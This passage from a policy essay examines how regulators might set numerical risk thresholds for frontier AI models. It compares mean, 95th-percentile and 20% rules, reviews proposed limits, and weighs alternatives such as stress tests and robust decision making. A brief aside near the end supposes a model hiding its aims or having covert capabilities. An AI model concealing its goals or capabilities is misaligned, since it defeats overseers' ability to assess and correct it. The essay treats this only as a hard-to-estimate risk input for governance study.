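| 90% range around the median | Mean rule | 95th percentile rule | 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 either way | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| A factor of 10 either way | 2.7 | 10 | 3.2 |
| A factor of 54 either way | 19 | 54 | 7.7 |

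The bottom row is the earlier three-factor example with independent inputs. Its median, 1 in a million, was a tenth of the 1 in 100,000 limit, so the developer would pass only the 20% rule.

#### Honest and artificial ranges

All three rules penalise a developer for admitting more uncertainty. If the developer in the bottom row claimed to know the risk within a factor of 3, it could pass the 95th percentile rule with a median 18 times higher than before. The median could be 15 times higher under the mean rule and about four times higher under the 20% rule. A regulator who adopts any of these rules therefore has to check how the developer chose its ranges.

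The mean rule has an advantage here if reviewers ask experts for the mean of each input instead of the median. If the inputs are independent, their means determine the mean of the product, so the developer gains nothing by narrowing the ranges around those means.

A developer can also pass the 95th percentile rule by describing a danger as rarer but worse. Suppose it thinks the risk is probably 1 in a million, but there is an 8% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. It fails, because the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000. If it instead reports a 4% chance that the risk is 1 in 500, the mean is almost the same, but the 95th percentile drops to 1 in a million and the developer passes. The mean rule would reject both versions.

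#### Reasons to gather evidence

Developers have a reason to do more tests if they fail and to stop if they pass. With the limit again at 1 in 100,000, two developers could both think the risk is probably 1 in a million but have different doubts.

| The developer's doubt | Mean rule | 95th percentile rule | 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
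| 4% chance that the risk is 1 in 100 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Suppose a test could settle each doubt. Under the 95th percentile rule, the first developer would want the test, since it has a 92% chance of showing that the model is acceptable. Under the mean rule, the developer already has approval and could only lose it by testing. These incentives are reversed for the second developer. Applying both rules would give both developers a reason to test, whereas the 20% rule gives neither a reason. But once a developer has passed, no statistic gives it a reason to look further, so the regulator would have to make the most important tests compulsory regardless of the current estimate.

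Default ranges would also help, because a developer would need evidence to use a narrower one. Suppose the regulator's default for each input in the three-factor example is a factor of 10 either way, and the developer has good evidence that narrows one input's range to a factor of 2 either way. If its best estimates stay the same, the mean falls from 19 to 7.8 in a million, and the developer passes the mean rule.

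Raman and colleagues mention two such rules for AI developers. One would require the mean "uplift" that a model gives its users to be below the threshold, and the other would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they want the developer to repeat the study with a larger sample. This is a sensible response to sampling error, but a larger sample won't show whether the people in the study resemble real attackers.

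### Who has proposed a limit?

All of these rules need a value for T. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for defining AI thresholds mainly in terms of risk, meaning likelihood and impact. They proposed that developers use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, rather than to decide releases directly.

The 2025 paper by Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends conservative thresholds for eight kinds of risk but deliberately sets no numerical red lines. Its examples use "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. It also cites a survey in which 51–78% of experts thought third parties should set the thresholds. Later that year, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) said it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*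 (2025) scored one company 8% for defining its risk tolerance and urged it to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

A few people have suggested figures for acceptable risk. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. With eight billion people, that is an average of 80 deaths a year. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a collection of limits from other industries, lists an American aviation standard that requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below 1 in a billion per flight-hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a similar public decision about acceptable failure rates for AI and finds that no major jurisdiction has made one.

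Limiting each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk to society. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group that favours quantitative risk tiers with matching safeguards, notes that society bears the combined risk from all companies. If 50 models each had an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 and the risks were independent, the total annual risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

#### The billion-dollar proposal

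In the most detailed recent proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues call for a common minimum for all frontier developers. For cyberattacks, they compare a model's additional expected harm with $1 billion a year. They use this figure only as a rough guide, and take it from California's SB 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. To keep that below $1 billion, the developer's access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. These figures are point estimates, and they left the Monte Carlo simulation to later work. They did test both ends of the range for the largest input, global cybercrime damage without AI, which runs from $100 billion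 to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, public access would add about $14 billion, so their conclusion about public access holds. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers depends much more on the inputs, most of which they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any figure.

The trigger is a test result, not the dollar estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. To prevent a single noisy run from deciding the matter, Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. But with their method, that bound is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a single lucky run would still trigger the obligation.

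The opposite error is more serious. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. If the rule used the upper bound instead, a developer would need 59 consecutive failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%. Switching from a lower-bound to an upper-bound rule would therefore give developers a reason to run more trials rather than fewer.

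Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no existing body could enforce their threshold. SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard.

#### What the companies have proposed

In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the US government could block a model only if it put at least 50 people at imminent risk of death or serious harm, or risked at least $1 billion in property damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the proposal contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The reported trigger specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely, so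 officials would still have to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance was enough.

OpenAI's earlier proposal has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for specifying in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure risk, define thresholds or choose assessors. A developer that could choose its own T would have little need to manipulate its distributions. ARI, an American advocacy group, insists that developers must not set the safety standards alone.

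### Could something else work better?

#### Verbal arguments and independent review

A regulator could require a qualitative safety case and pay an independent team to look for flaws in it. Estimating probability distributions takes time that analysts could spend looking for false premises, and METR found a poorly supported conclusion in one of Anthropic's reports without needing any calculations.

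Reviewers can also ask what else the developer could do to reduce risk. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety engineering principle that lets the person responsible for a risk accept it once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A board can apply this to one safeguard at a time without estimating the total risk, although it still needs a rough idea of how much each safeguard helps. Feakins and colleagues also identify a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a negligible chance of it makes the expected harm infinite, so no model could pass.

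But if a safety case describes risk only in words, two competent review teams could disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, which is hard to achieve with a word like "low".

#### Stress tests

A regulator could instead choose some pessimistic assumptions and ask every developer what would happen under them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

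In the three-factor example, a stress test might assume that the safeguards fail completely. The risk would then be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the original estimate. The regulator could set a separate limit for this case, and a developer who exceeded it would need a second line of defence. Because the regulator fixes the assumption, a developer can't pass by choosing a narrow range for it. The regulator would have to judge how pessimistic to make the assumptions, since few capable models would pass if every safeguard failed and every user were malicious.

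#### Safety margins

Raman and colleagues would set thresholds where an increase in risk is "substantial", well before it becomes "severe". For models with published weights, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. A fixed margin is easy to apply, and a developer can't shrink it by claiming to be certain.

It also doesn't shrink when a developer has better evidence, and someone has to choose its size. Propagation can help them choose. If a risk is the product of three independent inputs, each known to within a factor of 10, the earlier table implies a margin of 19 under the mean rule or 54 under the 95th percentile rule. A regulator could do this calculation once, adopt a margin of 50 and require only best estimates from developers.

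#### Choices that work under many models

In robust decision making, analysts start with the available choices and identify the assumptions under which each one would turn out badly. They look for a choice that is acceptable across many models, even if it isn't the best under any of them.

Consider the earlier developer whose model may have a hidden flaw, which a limited release would reveal. Suppose that starting small also costs $30 million in delayed benefits if the model is harmless. The average results are then:

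| Choice | Model is harmless | Model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | $400 million | −$2.6 billion |
| Limited release first | $370 million | −$260 million |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The limited release has the highest expected value if the chance of a flaw is between about 1.3% and 59%. The board only has to agree that the chance is in that range, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact probability when there is little data.

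I think this is the strongest alternative for risks that nobody can quantify well. It works best when there is a cautious middle option, and there is none when publishing a model's weights. The analyst also has to value each outcome and think of the important ways the model might fail, so overlooking a scenario does as much harm here as in a simulation.

### What would it cost?

Cost figures for AI developers are hard to find, but SaferAI estimates that each risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert. If a developer needed nine models, each with nine experts working the equivalent of two full weeks, the total would be more than three years of expert time. A large developer can pay for that, but it may not find enough qualified people. Jackson, Raman and colleagues report that workshop participants thought risk modelling was already under-resourced.

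Language models could replace some of the experts, as they did in eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios. Jackson, Raman and colleagues warn that this could be circular, because the system estimating the risk may be of the same kind as the system that poses it.

The work also grows quickly as a model gains inputs. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. If a regulator demanded a figure for every pair, developers might leave inputs out. Shared components, such as a standard list of the steps in an attack, would reduce the work and make results easier to compare. They would help small developers most, because no company would have to build its own model from scratch.

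Delay depends on how often developers have to start again. Workshop participants generally wanted updates after real changes, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not just on a fixed schedule. If a new release changed only two inputs, the developer could re-estimate those and rerun the simulation in an afternoon, provided the rest of the simulation still applied.

#### Secrets and lawsuits

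A full risk model for a biological attack would show which steps are hardest and how much AI helps with each, and terrorists could use that information. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and only trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought the structure of a model was often more useful to others than its exact inputs, and less sensitive. A developer could publish the list of attack routes it considered and the assumptions that mattered most, and give the probability distributions only to the regulator.

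Publishing a number also creates legal exposure. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could quote the developer's estimate that the accident had a 1 in 500 chance of happening. The workshop's experts suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. It should not cover a published figure that contradicted the company's internal estimates.

#### Defending the figure

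A requirement for numbers can change what a company pays attention to. Raman and colleagues call probabilistic risk assessment highly useful, but warn that relying on it alone may lead to a "one-sided focus" on dangers to which people can assign meaningful probabilities. A safety team that has to defend an estimate of 1 in a million might spend its time on the inputs reviewers will question instead of looking for attack routes the analysis has missed.

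Developers may also avoid sensitive tests. If a better test detects a small increase in dangerous ability and so raises the reported risk, the company would have done better with a cruder one. Raman and colleagues therefore advise against setting thresholds so low that any detectable increase counts as intolerable. A small increase should lead to more investigation rather than an automatic ban.

### Mandate, justified omission or trial

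A full mandate would require developers to give a probability distribution for every important input and propagate them all into an overall risk estimate. This would make companies comparable and give them no excuse for leaving an input out. It would also force them to invent distributions where they have no evidence, such as for the probability that a model is hiding its aims. If a regulator then compared the overall estimate with a limit, those invented distributions would have legal force.

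A "justify if omitted" duty would work more like NICE's reference case. Propagation would be the default, and a developer would have to justify omitting any input and show how much the omission could matter, for example by giving an upper bound or a separate scenario. For ransomware, the developer probably couldn't justify an omission. For misalignment, it might report that the risk would reach the limit if the chance of covert capabilities were above 1 in 2,700, without estimating that chance. The default has to be binding, because when South Korea merely encouraged drug companies to run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, most didn't. The regulator would also have to reject general excuses, such as that the risk model is incomplete.

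In a trial period, developers would do the full analysis but send it only to the regulator, and no release would depend on the result. Developers would face less legal risk and could experiment with methods. The regulator could learn how long the work takes, which inputs cause most of the spread in the results, and what default ranges would be reasonable. But the public would learn little, and outside experts couldn't correct mistakes. Companies might also lobby to extend the trial indefinitely, so the law would need to set an end date at the start.

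A trial can show whether developers can do the analysis, but not whether they would do it honestly when a release depended on the result. German banks, for example, lowered their default estimates only where those estimates affected their capital requirements. A regulator could still measure how much the method can be manipulated by giving every developer the same fictional AI model and test results and asking each for a risk distribution. If their means differed by a factor of 100, the regulator would know that a company could change its result that much through judgement alone. It could then prescribe the most influential assumptions before the results began to affect release decisions.
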